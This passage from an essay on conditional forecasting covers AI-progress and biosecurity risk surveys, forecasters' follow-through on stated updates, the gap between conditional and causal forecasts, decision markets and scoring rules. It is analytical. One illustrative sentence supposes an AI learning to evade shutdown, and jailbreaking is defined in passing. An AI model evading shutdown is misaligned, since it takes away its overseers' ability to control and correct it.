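Cunningham may be right about some people, and Karger and colleagues about others. Anthropic's staff and the public disagree widely about what AI will be able to do by 2030. Economists disagree less about that, at least about rapid progress, so more of their disagreement is about its effects. Karger and colleagues had only 27 participants from AI companies, and they note that their sample may have missed the people in the industry who expect the most extreme progress.

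### If AI progress tripled

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried more specific conditions in a 2025 pilot study. They asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to speed up threefold, and what would follow if it did. All the experts had some experience forecasting AI trends, but only five had research experience in machine learning or an advanced degree in a related field. Some participants' answers to the same question differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily change in a larger study.

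The researchers defined a threefold speedup as effective compute growing by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When participants were asked to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at month-long, open-ended AI research projects, the medians were 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

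The condition shrank the gap from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters moved. By the law of total probability, a person who held both of the superforecasters' medians could give the condition at most a 44% chance (0.08 / 0.18). The experts barely moved, which is harder to interpret. They may have thought that AI would almost certainly be this good, in which case they disagreed with the superforecasters about how likely such AI was. Or they may have thought that progress could triple without it, in which case they disagreed about other causes of a speedup. Knowing how likely each group thought the condition was would help distinguish these explanations.

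Other conditions had different results. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, because many participants already expected this by 2027. A stronger condition brought back the disagreement. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human AI researchers, the experts in the pilot thought a threefold speedup more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. So the near agreement at 20.5% and 18% applies to one level of AI ability and may not hold for more capable systems. (The 8% now looks low. By METR's estimate in November 2026, Anthropic was already making progress at about twice its historical rate.)

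The groups were much further apart on what a speedup would do to the world. Participants estimated the probability of four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year. For every event, the superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they supposed that progress had sped up threefold or tenfold, but the gap remained.

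METR reports that the estimates rose by similar proportions. If both groups doubled their estimates, for example, 18% would become 36% and 0.5% would become 1%, and the gap would grow from 17.5 percentage points to 35. The two groups would agree about how much a speedup multiplies the risk but still disagree about how large the risk is.

But the groups sometimes imagined different things. The experts generally assumed that a threefold speedup meant AGI, and that AGI would cause huge changes in energy use. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether a speedup implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would have such effects, citing physical and technical limits and human intervention. Some of the gap is therefore a disagreement about effects. The rest may come from different beliefs about how capable AI would be after the speedup, which a condition stated only in terms of effective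 compute doesn't specify.

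## Do forecasters update as they said they would?

Suppose a skeptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.2%, but at 1% if AI learns to evade shutdown. The skeptic is also predicting their own future opinion, which should be about 1% if that happens. Researchers can test that prediction by recording the conditional forecast, waiting to see whether the condition comes true, and asking the same person again.

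Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of some disaster at 2%, or at 8% if an AI passes a certain exam. The AI passes, and the forecaster now says 5%. A simple measure of follow-through is the share of the stated change that they actually made:

(new forecast − old forecast) / (stated forecast − old forecast) = (5 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 50%.

A score below 100% doesn't prove that the forecaster went back on their word. They should move to 8% only if the exam result is all they have learned. If a government has meanwhile introduced safeguards that halve the risk, they should move to 4%, which gives a score of 33%.

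The AI may also pass in a way the forecaster hadn't pictured, such as years early or by a trick that makes the exam seem less important. Some people drop out between surveys, and answers about tiny probabilities can drift even when nothing relevant has happened. Researchers could measure the drift by re-surveying a second group without telling them the news, but it is hard to keep AI news from people who follow the field.

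### The virology test

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. It had invited about 1,500 specialists, so those who took part may not be typical. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median specialist put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%.

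Participants then forecast the same risk under 13 suppositions about what language models could do in early 2026. One was that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Under that supposition, the median specialist put the risk at 1.5%, five times as high as before. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

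Someone who held both medians could have given this result at most a 20% chance, because 0.2 × 1.5% already equals the full 0.3%. They probably thought it much less likely, since most participants didn't expect AI to do so well until after 2030. But by April 2025, tests with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio had shown that OpenAI's o3 model could match a group of top virologists.

Such an early pass could justify a forecast on either side of the promised 1.5%. A forecaster might go above it if they conclude that AI is improving faster than they thought, or stay below it if they conclude that the test was easier than they thought and less relevant to real laboratory work. The recorded forecast doesn't distinguish between these reactions because it specified only that the test would be passed, not that this would happen earlier than expected.

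Participants also considered safeguards, but under a different supposition, that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus. The median specialist put the risk at 1.25% in that case, and at 0.4% if two kinds of safeguard were also in place. AI companies would keep their leading models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules), and major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar products to screen customers and orders. We therefore can't infer from the 0.4% what the specialists would have said about safeguards after AI passed the virology test.

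TIME covered the study under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". This presents a conditional forecast as a current one, which is justified only if the specialists would have stuck to their 1.5% after hearing about o3, and they might not have. TIME also reported that the institute planned to survey the same people again to find out, but the institute doesn't seem to have published the results.

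### A trial that surprised the forecasters

The institute has published a before-and-after survey about a different piece of news. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in summer 2025 to test whether language models help novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a set of tasks. About half could use the internet but not language models, and the rest could use both. The main measure was the share who completed three core tasks.

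Before the results came out, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the predictions with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
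| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages represent five people out of 76 and four out of 77, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant.

The 77 forecasters also estimated the risk that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them learned the results of the trial and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

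This is a small change for people who had expected AI to more than double the success rate, and it is hard to separate from noise. Parry and colleagues give the first-round median for all 77 people as 0.3% in the main text but 0.2% in a footnote. If the footnote is right, leaving out the 12 people who didn't return changes the median as much as the trial did.

People may have changed their estimates because they saw each other's forecasts before answering again, rather than because of the trial. The middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, so anyone near either end had a reason to reconsider. Parry and colleagues found much closer agreement in the second round, which they attribute to both the trial and the shared forecasts.

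The 15 people who had best predicted the trial were less surprised by its results, so they had less reason to change their minds about outbreaks. But six of them (40%) lowered their risk estimates, the same share as among the other 50. With so few people this could be chance, but it would also make sense if many of the changes had little to do with the trial.

### What they had said they would do

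Active Site wanted the forecasters to record in advance how different trial results would affect their estimates of the risk. The conditional forecasts that Parry and colleagues report differ slightly because they concern an imagined repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models.

| Share of the AI-assisted group that succeeds in 2026 | Median outbreak risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
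| 50% | 1.3% |

The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI-assisted group to succeed in 2025, and 5.2% did. In the table, lowering the success rate from 25% to 5% cuts the risk by 57%, but the forecasters' actual median risk estimate fell by only a third. If the table stands in for the missing statement of how they would update, they moved a little over half as far as they should have.

But the comparison doesn't work. A forecaster can reasonably find a 5% success rate in 2026 more reassuring than the same rate in 2025, because it would mean that another year of AI progress hadn't raised the rate. The forecasters' initial answers don't match the table either, since they expected a success rate of about 25% in 2025 but put the risk at 0.3%, which the table pairs with a 5% success rate. A fair test would need each person's forecast conditional on the 2025 result and the same person's forecast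 after learning that result. As with the earlier surveys, group medians can't replace these individual answers.

Respondents did change their minds more about questions more closely related to the trial. After seeing the results, they expected only 7% of an AI-assisted group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They also lowered their forecasts that novices could complete a longer laboratory procedure by much more than their forecasts of outbreaks. One would expect this if they believed the trial but thought the risk of an outbreak depends on many other things.

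A small change may also have been the right response. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, but only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

Take someone who initially thinks it equally likely that AI triples novices' odds or doesn't help at all. They put the outbreak risk at 0.4% if AI helps and 0.2% if it doesn't, or 0.3% overall. The trial had a 27% chance of finding no significant benefit if AI helps, and about a 95% chance if it doesn't. After the trial, the chance that AI helps is

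0.27 / (0.27 + 0.95) = 22%,

and the overall risk is 0.22 × 0.4% + 0.78 × 0.2%, or 0.24%. If this person had been wondering about a doubling instead of a tripling, the risk would fall only to 0.28%. By this standard, the people who kept their forecasts at 0.3% weren't being stubborn, and a drop to 0.2% may be too large. (The calculation uses only the fact that the result wasn't significant. The AI-assisted group did slightly worse, which is somewhat stronger evidence against a large benefit.)

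Hong and colleagues also give reasons for caution about the main result. AI-assisted participants were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and newer models may help more. An outbreak in 2028 would depend on the models available then, and accidents by trained scientists would also count.

### Why was the risk still 0.3%?

AI had already matched the virologists when Active Site approached the institute in August 2025. If the new forecasters had thought like the earlier specialists and updated as those specialists said they would, their first answers should have been nearer 1.5% than 0.3%. At first glance, they do not seem to have updated that way.

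However, the institute didn't set out to compare the two surveys, and differences between them could hide an update. The 0.3% in the first survey came from specialists alone, while superforecasters made up 39% of the second sample. This could explain why the estimates stayed low. If the second group would have said 0.1% before AI passed the test, 0.3% would be a large increase. The second definition also included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage without killing 100,000 people, but that should have raised the estimates, so it can't explain why they stayed low.

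Some respondents may not have known about the test result, and others may have expected safeguards to offset the added risk. TIME reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to stop their models from responding to prompts about bioweapons, though the law didn't yet require DNA companies to screen orders. Someone who expected both safeguards by 2028 could accept everything in the earlier study and still give a figure close to 0.3%.

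Skepticism about AI's practical usefulness is a less convincing explanation. These forecasters gave their 0.3% before they saw the trial results, when the median forecaster still expected AI to raise novices' success rate from 12% to 27%. They evidently thought AI would help in the laboratory, but not enough to make an epidemic five times as likely.

The planned survey of the original participants would avoid most of these problems. The institute could tell them that AI had matched the virologists, ask them to estimate the 2028 risk again, and then ask what they would have said if AI had failed the test. The last answer would help separate the effect of the test result from the effect of everything else they had learned since early 2025.

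### Psychologists kept their word

The best direct test is *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021), which studied how 1,096 psychologists responded when other researchers repeated well-known experiments. Each psychologist read about up to three of the original experiments and gave the probability that each effect was real and more than trivially small. A randomly chosen group then read the plans for the repeat experiments and predicted what they would believe after each of six possible results. The others made no such predictions, so the study could test whether writing down a prediction affects how people later update their beliefs.

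The psychologists learned the real results 1 to 1.5 years later and gave new probabilities without a reminder of their old ones. UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists’ Beliefs in New Study* (2021), a summary of the published paper, reports that they were good at predicting how their beliefs would change. McDiarmid had expected them to change their minds less than they had predicted.

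McDiarmid also calculated how far each participant should have moved, given their original belief and the strength of the new evidence. In one worked example, a psychologist is 85% sure that an effect is more than trivial, but a large repeat experiment then finds almost no effect. If the psychologist trusts the new experiment, the probability should fall to about 27%. On average, participants moved in the right direction but not far enough. People can therefore update as much as they said they would and still underreact, if the change they predicted was too small.

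These psychologists had an easier task than AI forecasters. They knew the repeat experiment would take place, and they considered precise numerical results from a kind of study they understood well. Whether an AI has "matched a top team" is vaguer, and its connection to an epidemic is much less direct.

### Supposing something is harder than seeing it

*Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) tested whether 450 people responded differently to imagined evidence than to the same evidence once they had seen it. A computer picked one of two bags at random and drew a colored ball from it. Participants knew how many balls of each color were in each bag, and had to give the probability that the ball came from bag A. Some saw the ball before answering, while others had to suppose that it was a particular color.

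Those who only imagined the ball missed the correct probability by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with seven for those who saw it. Those who imagined it also reacted less to the evidence. For example, if bag A is 80% blue and bag B is 20% blue, the correct probability of bag A after a blue draw is 80%. Judging by the average strength of reactions, people who see the ball would say about 74%, and those who imagine it about 71%.

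If forecasters behave the same way, they will change their minds *more* than they said they would. The psychologists don't seem to have changed their minds more than they predicted, and the game compared different people rather than one person's stated and later answers. But in both studies, people's answers about imagined evidence were too cautious. This is reason to suspect that some of the tiny stated updates about AI risk are too small, even if the forecasters would later update by the amount they stated.

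Aina and colleagues asked a third group to consider both colors side by side, as in the paired questions on Metaculus. This removed most of the extra error when the two colors were equally informative, but it didn't help when one was more informative than the other. Most conditions in AI forecasting are lopsided like this. For example, an AI passing a difficult test ahead of schedule would be far more informative than another year without a pass.

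### The right direction but the wrong distance

In real forecasting, nobody knows exactly how far a piece of news should move a forecast. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by having 24 AI models forecast events in a computer strategy game. They replayed each of eight games 1,000 times from the same point. The share of replays in which an event occurred gave its true probability, and the share among only those replays in which some other fact held gave its probability given that fact.

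The AI models made a forecast, learned one true fact about what happened next, and forecast again. When the fact should have moved the probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved it in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged how far to move it so often that, on average, their new forecasts were no more accurate than their old ones. The models mostly ran with little time to reason, and they hadn't said beforehand how they would update. People may do better. The result is still a reason for caution about the count of 26 forecasters who lowered their outbreak estimates and nine who raised them, because it shows only the direction of each change.

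## Can a conditional forecast show what a policy would do?

Governments can decide whether to cap computing power or require safety tests, but not whether an AI will pass a virology exam, so conditional forecasts about policies look like the most useful kind. Sarma and colleagues recommend building AGI forecasts around them. They argue that decisionmakers have underused forecasts, and want forecasters to say how the expected date of AGI, or the path of AI capabilities, would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. They also think senior officials will have to coordinate this, because agencies rarely start planning around forecasts on their own.

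Suppose an official asks forecasters how a safety law's passage would change their forecast of an AI catastrophe, and they put the risk at 9.5% if the law passes and 5% if it doesn't. The forecasters could give these answers while believing that the law would reduce the risk, so the official could be wrong to conclude that the law is dangerous.

### A helpful law that looks harmful

In this example, a frightening AI incident has a 20% chance of happening next year. It would be evidence that AI is harder to control than people had thought, so it would raise the estimated risk of catastrophe. It would also make legislators more likely to pass the law. The table divides 1,000 equally likely futures by whether there is an incident and whether the law then passes.

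| | Futures | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, law | 150 | 18 | 12% |
| Incident, no law | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| No incident, law | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| No incident, no law | 750 | 30 | 4% |
| All futures with the law | 200 | 19 | 9.5% |
| All futures without the law | 800 | 40 | 5% |

The law cuts the risk from 20% to 12% if there has been an incident, and from 4% to 2% if there hasn't. It looks harmful only because an incident occurs in 75% of the futures with the law and about 6% of the futures without it.

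The official wanted a causal forecast, meaning a forecast of what passing the law would change. Statisticians write P(A | do(B)) for the probability of A if someone makes B happen, to distinguish it from P(A | B). To calculate it from the table, keep the chance of an incident at 20% whether or not the law passes:

risk if the law is imposed = 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2% = 4.0%

risk if the law is blocked = 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 4% = 7.2%.

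The law therefore lowers the risk by 3.2 percentage points. To calculate this, the official needs four conditional forecasts instead of two, plus the chance of an incident. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives a similar, older example, in which the decision is the 2016 US presidential election and the complicating factor is whether Kim Jong-un stays in power.

The error can also make a policy look better than it is. The biosecurity specialists described earlier estimated a lower risk of an epidemic when they assumed safeguards were in place. Part of that reduction could reflect a belief that governments that require DNA screening are also more careful in other ways.

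Adding a condition helps only if it is the right one. Forecasters must account for everything that affects both the law and the catastrophe, but must not hold fixed anything that the law changes. In the example, the incident comes before the law. If the law came first and worked mainly by preventing incidents, comparing only futures with an incident would hide most of its benefit. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight warns in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that choosing the right conditions is usually hard and sometimes impossible.

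Dynomight's example is a 2022 play-money market on whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year. Its prices implied an 18% chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Traders may have feared that NATO and Russian planes would clash. But declaring the zone would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people knew, and so more likely to do other dangerous things, such as sending in tanks. Leaders' temperaments are much harder to specify in a forecasting question than an incident is. Forecasts conditional on AI laws have the same problem, because a government that suddenly passed a drastic law might have seen secret evidence of danger.

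### Should prices make the decision?

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organizations use betting markets to choose between policies. Hanson later called this idea futarchy when applied to government. To decide on a proposed law, for example, a government could use two markets for a contract that pays $1 if no AI disaster happens by 2035. Traders in the first market get their money back unless the law passes, and traders in the second get it back unless the law fails. If the contract costs more in the first market, the government passes the law. Traders who misjudge the outcome lose money, which gives them a reason to be careful.

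Market prices can seem to show causal effects even without conditional markets. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) estimated that a candidate named Platner was reducing the Democrats' chance of winning an election by about ten percentage points, compared with an unknown replacement. The estimate was based on how the party's odds moved with the odds of Platner dropping out. It assumes that the news behind those movements didn't hurt the Democrats in other ways. If people traded contracts on the Democrats' chances with and without Platner, those conditional prices wouldn't have to be inferred, but a scandal that made Platner quit might still damage the replacement.

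*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) argues that letting the market decide doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a bent coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 20% of the time or one that lands heads 60% of the time, so the overall chance of heads is 40%. A contract pays $1 for heads, but a computer first scans the coin and cancels the bet if heads is the less likely side. Buyers should pay up to 60 cents, because they get a refund if it is the 20% coin. A market that cancels bets when the price is low acts like a less accurate scanner, so traders bid more than they think the contract would be worth if the flip were certain to go ahead.

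The market can even price the worse option higher. For example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Only the coin with the higher price gets flipped, and bets on the other are refunded. If traders expect to learn which way B lands before the market closes, they will pay nearly $1 for a bet on B landing heads, since they will get their money back if it turns out to always land tails. The same could happen with two AI laws if one has a modest but well-understood benefit and the other will either work very well or fail.

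*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money platform Manifold, ran this market and promised to reveal, a day before it closed, which kind of coin B was. Traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted. By the time the market closed, though, everyone knew the answer, and the prices indicated the right choice.

Dynomight also proves that changing the payouts can't fix this. If traders get a refund whenever the price ends below some threshold, their winnings don't depend on what would have happened in those cases. Two traders can disagree completely about those cases and still be willing to pay the same price, so the price can't reveal what either believes about them.

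One commenter objected that the argument fails for options that look likely to be chosen. In a hypothetical market on cancer treatments, amputating the left leg is the best choice only if certain test results come back. While amputation looks unlikely, buying its contract is nearly free because the buyer will probably get a refund. Once amputation looks likely to be chosen regardless of the tests, anyone who thinks it won't work has reason to sell. On this view, the prices of unpopular options are unreliable, but the market may still rank the best option first.

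### Hanson's replies

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that both Bailey's market and a harder version designed by Dynomight produce badly biased prices. In the harder version, a random number from 1 to 30 is drawn every day. A 1 ends the market at once, a 2 reveals the truth about coin B, and any other number does nothing. The market is as likely to end before the truth comes out as after, so a fair price p for coin B must satisfy

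0.5 × (0.59 − p) + 0.5 × 0.59 × (1 − p) = 0,

which gives about 74 cents. The first term covers a flip made in ignorance, and the second covers a flip made after traders learn that B always lands heads. (If they learn that it always lands tails, they get their money back.) The market will therefore choose B over A if it ends early. That costs only one percentage point here, but the same calculation gives a price of 62 cents if B has just a 45% chance of being the good coin. The market would then pick an option that is 15 points worse, which is hard to reconcile with the commenter's more hopeful view.

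Hanson replies that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone makes the decision. A government can avoid this by announcing that it is about to decide and using the prices at that moment. If it doesn't know when it will decide, it can open a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options. It should also publish what the decisionmakers know, or let people with that knowledge trade.

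This seems right about markets whose owner controls the timing. *Decision Selection Bias*, on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, states the general principle that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision depends on information that isn't in the prices. The post describes a case in which prices wrongly favor keeping a chief executive, but reports that such mistakes are rare across many other patterns of uncertainty. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, provided people treat their prices as skeptically as they would observational statistics.

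### Deciding at random

Medical researchers deal with the same problem by assigning treatments at random. A decisionmaker could likewise choose a policy at random, which would also fix a problem with how experts are paid.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. In the market's forecast, A has a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B has an 80% chance. One expert thinks the chances are 70% and 80%. The manager pays experts for improving the forecast, but can only check the forecast for the developer who is hired. If the expert is honest, B gets the job and the expert earns nothing. By pretending that B's chance is below 70%, the expert can get A hired and collect the reward for correcting A's forecast.

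Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm had already proved that no scoring rule can reliably reward honest forecasts in such a market if the manager always picks the option that looks best. Chen and colleagues extended the result to any decision rule that sometimes gives an option no chance of being chosen. They also showed that if every option has some chance, the manager can reliably reward honest forecasts by dividing each score by the probability of the option chosen. If an option with a 5% chance is chosen, for example, its score is multiplied by 20. Because that option is chosen only one time in 20 on average, an expert can expect the same reward for improving the forecast for that option as for improving any other, and has no reason to influence the choice.

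This has a drawback, because the manager must occasionally pick an option that the experts consider worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that doing so less often makes the rewards more erratic and increases the manager's largest possible loss. If an option with a 1% chance of being picked is chosen, its scores are multiplied by 100.

Dynomight describes a version that is easier to run. The decisionmaker rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, all bets are refunded and the decisionmaker does whatever seems best, using the prices as advice. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin flip makes the decision. Traders know that their bets will count only if the choice is random, so the prices should reflect the effects of each option.

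Hanson suggests that a government that already uses futarchy randomly reject 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept, because randomly keeping an old policy usually does less harm than randomly adopting a bad new one. The market would also have to be conditional on the rejection being random, a point raised by a commenter, because most rejected proposals would still have been rejected for a reason. If traders bet separately on the random rejections, the price of those bets can be compared with the price for accepted proposals, and the difference estimates the effect of the proposals that the government favors.

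### Which remedies could work for AI laws?

A legislature is unlikely to decide a national AI law at random, but smaller decisions are better candidates for randomization. A regulator without enough staff to inspect every AI developer could choose which ones to inspect by lottery, and forecasters could predict how inspections will affect security breaches at the chosen companies. A lottery can't show how inspections affect the risk of a global catastrophe, because such a catastrophe would affect everyone, regardless of which companies had been inspected.

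Outside forecasters can't set up a lottery unless the decisionmaker cooperates. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw*, which defends markets that are usually canceled, gives the example of someone worried that Apple will sue them. That person can't commit Apple to deciding at random, and a forecasting institute can't commit Congress to it either.

A close vote can sometimes replace a lottery. Hanson has proposed election markets in which bets count only if the vote is nearly tied, so that the winner is close to random. The same could be done for a bill that passes or fails by one or two votes. But a law that barely passes may be easier to repeal, so its effects could differ from those of a popular law. Most of these bets would also be canceled, which gives traders little reason to take part.

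The most practical remedy is to ask the question shortly before the decision. A question about "a US licensing law by 2030" leaves years for incidents, elections and new research to influence whether the law passes, which is the sequence Hanson warns against. Asking about a particular bill a week before the vote leaves much less time for this and rules out reverse causation, in which the predicted outcome leads to the law. But forecasters still wouldn't know legislators' private reasons for their votes. Hanson's remedy is to let insiders trade, which would be awkward if they had seen classified tests of AI models, so publishing a summary of the tests seems better.

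Forecasters who must ask years in advance can still add the most important incidents as conditions, as in the example with 1,000 futures, or they can ask experts to estimate the policy's effect directly.

### Six policies, asked about as effects

Karger and colleagues asked participants to estimate what each of six policies would do in isolation, ignoring the political or other conditions under which the US might adopt it. The table gives the economists' median answers for 2030, in percentage points. Where there are two figures, one is for the world they expected and the other is for a world with rapid AI progress.

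| Policy | Effect on yearly growth | Effect on labor force participation |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining: up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers | 0.1 or 0.2 | 0.5 or 1 |
| Unemployment insurance: 75% of past salary for up to 18 months for displaced workers | 0 | 0 |
| Universal basic income: $1,000 a month for every adult | 0 | −2 |
| Federal AI program: 0.4% of GDP a year for research and infrastructure | 0.2 or 0.3 | 0 |
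| Compute tax: $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy AI electricity use | 0 | 0 |
| Job guarantee: at least $15 an hour for anyone who wants work | 0 | 1 or 2 |

The estimates for each policy include the effects of how it would be funded or how the money it raised would be spent. For example, a sales tax would fund the basic income, and consumers would receive the compute tax revenue as checks.

Under rapid AI progress, economists expected retraining to add 0.2 percentage points to growth and 1 point to labor force participation, or about 2.76 million people. Without that assumption, they expected both effects to be half as large. By contrast, they expected the federal program, called a Manhattan Project for AI in the survey, to add 0.3 points to growth overall but only 0.2 under rapid progress. Perhaps they thought the government would have less to add if companies were already advancing quickly.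 The program would have cost about $120 billion in 2025, when five large technology companies together made $448 billion in capital investments.

The median forecasts of zero for the compute tax can mean that most economists expected no effect, or that some expected gains and others losses. They also don't measure the tax's effect on safety, because the survey asked about growth and employment, not the date of AGI or the risk of catastrophe. About 46% of economists opposed the tax. Their support for policies didn't simply follow their forecasts. For example, 62% favored the better unemployment insurance despite expecting it to change neither measure, while only 14% favored the job guarantee.

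Asking for a policy's effect avoids the mistake of crediting the policy with growth that has another cause. Some participants wrote that rapid AI progress would make a universal basic income inevitable. Suppose the government would adopt one only if progress were rapid. The same economists' growth forecast for 2025–29 was 0.8 points higher under rapid progress than overall, so their forecast conditional on a basic income would be higher by the same amount. A reader could easily attribute the extra growth to the policy, although the economists put its effect on growth at zero.

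But nobody can score these answers in the usual way. If Congress creates the retraining program and growth is 2.8%, we still won't know what growth would have been without the program. An economist who predicted a gain of 0.1 points and one who predicted a loss of 0.5 could both claim to be right. Karger and colleagues offered prizes for the most insightful written explanations, which reward a good argument rather than an accurate number.

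Later research can sometimes provide a substitute for the missing outcome. Karger and colleagues cite a study of an existing US program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. The study compared people just on either side of a cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity, and estimated that the program shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters and raised total earnings by more than $18,000. Researchers could compare a forecaster's estimate for a retraining program with a result like that. But a change of 0.1 points in national growth would be almost impossible to detect, so questions about individual workers' earnings would be easier to check than questions about the whole economy.

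### Worlds that can be replayed

In a computer game, researchers can see what happens both with a policy and without it. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, ran a program that used the strategy game Civilization V to test forecasts of a policy's effects. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute is now using Freeciv, a clone of Civilization. Its researchers can load a saved game, change only one thing and play on many times to measure the true effect of the change.

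Sorting finished replays of a game by whether some fact held, as in ForecastBench-Sim, gives only a conditional answer. Suppose computer-controlled players tend to build city walls when an enemy army approaches. Cities with new walls might then fall more often than cities without them, just as the safety law was associated with more catastrophes. To find the effect of walls, researchers would have to start every replay from the same saved game, adding walls in half and preventing them in the rest. If the conditional and causal answers differed, a forecaster who gave the same answer to both questions would be wrong about at least one, and the researchers could measure by how much.

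These tests are mainly for AI forecasters. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the institute had found them significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the idea of a conditional. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute was working on a new comparison in November 2026.

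One clear advantage of AI is that it doesn't get tired. Ten yes-or-no facts that might influence both a law and a catastrophe can combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. No panel of experts would forecast the risk with and without the law for every combination, but an AI could do so easily. Averaging the results, as in the incident example, would give a causal forecast. At least one company already tries something similar, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. The method would still go wrong if the ten facts left out something important, such as what legislators privately know, or included something that the law itself would change.

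Alexander thinks the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be about as large in Freeciv as in the real world, even though the world is harder to forecast. This is a reasonable first guess, but the game has fixed rules and leaves a complete record, whereas the first major AI law might work in ways that no earlier case has shown. If an AI couldn't separate the effect of city walls from the effect of an approaching army, that would be stronger evidence that it can't yet advise on regulation than success would be that it can.

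## How can conditional forecasts be scored, and how accurate are they?

If a law passes, researchers can score a forecast that was conditional on its passing the same way they score an ordinary forecast, though nobody can score an estimate of the law's effect. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

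The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect these average scores:

answering 70%: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

answering 90%: 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

Some rules that sound just as sensible aren't proper. If the penalty were the gap itself instead of its square, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for answering 70% but only 0.30 for answering 100%, so exaggerating would improve their expected score.

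Organizers score a conditional forecast as usual if its condition comes true and void it if it doesn't. The scoring rule is still proper as long as the forecasts don't influence whether the condition comes true. Because the forecast counts only in futures where the condition holds, forecasters do best by reporting the probability they assign to the outcome in those futures.

### What voided forecasts cost

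If researchers ask 100 questions, each with a condition that has a 10% chance of coming true, they will be able to score only about ten of them. That is too few to reliably tell good forecasters from mediocre ones. Suppose every outcome really has a 50% chance, and one forecaster always answers 50% while another always answers 60%. The first forecaster gets the better score 82% of the time over 100 scored questions, but only 62% of the time over ten.

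Researchers can score fewer forecasts when the conditions are rarer. If they ask 100 questions whose conditions each have a 1% chance of being met, they can expect to score one, and there is a 37% chance that they score none. Some of the conditions that matter most are even less likely. The median skeptic in the adversarial collaboration gave a 0.25% chance to the red flag in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. Researchers would need about 400 questions with conditions this unlikely to expect to score one. They would learn much sooner how well people forecast under likely conditions, such as another year of compute growth, but that skill may not carry over to rare ones.

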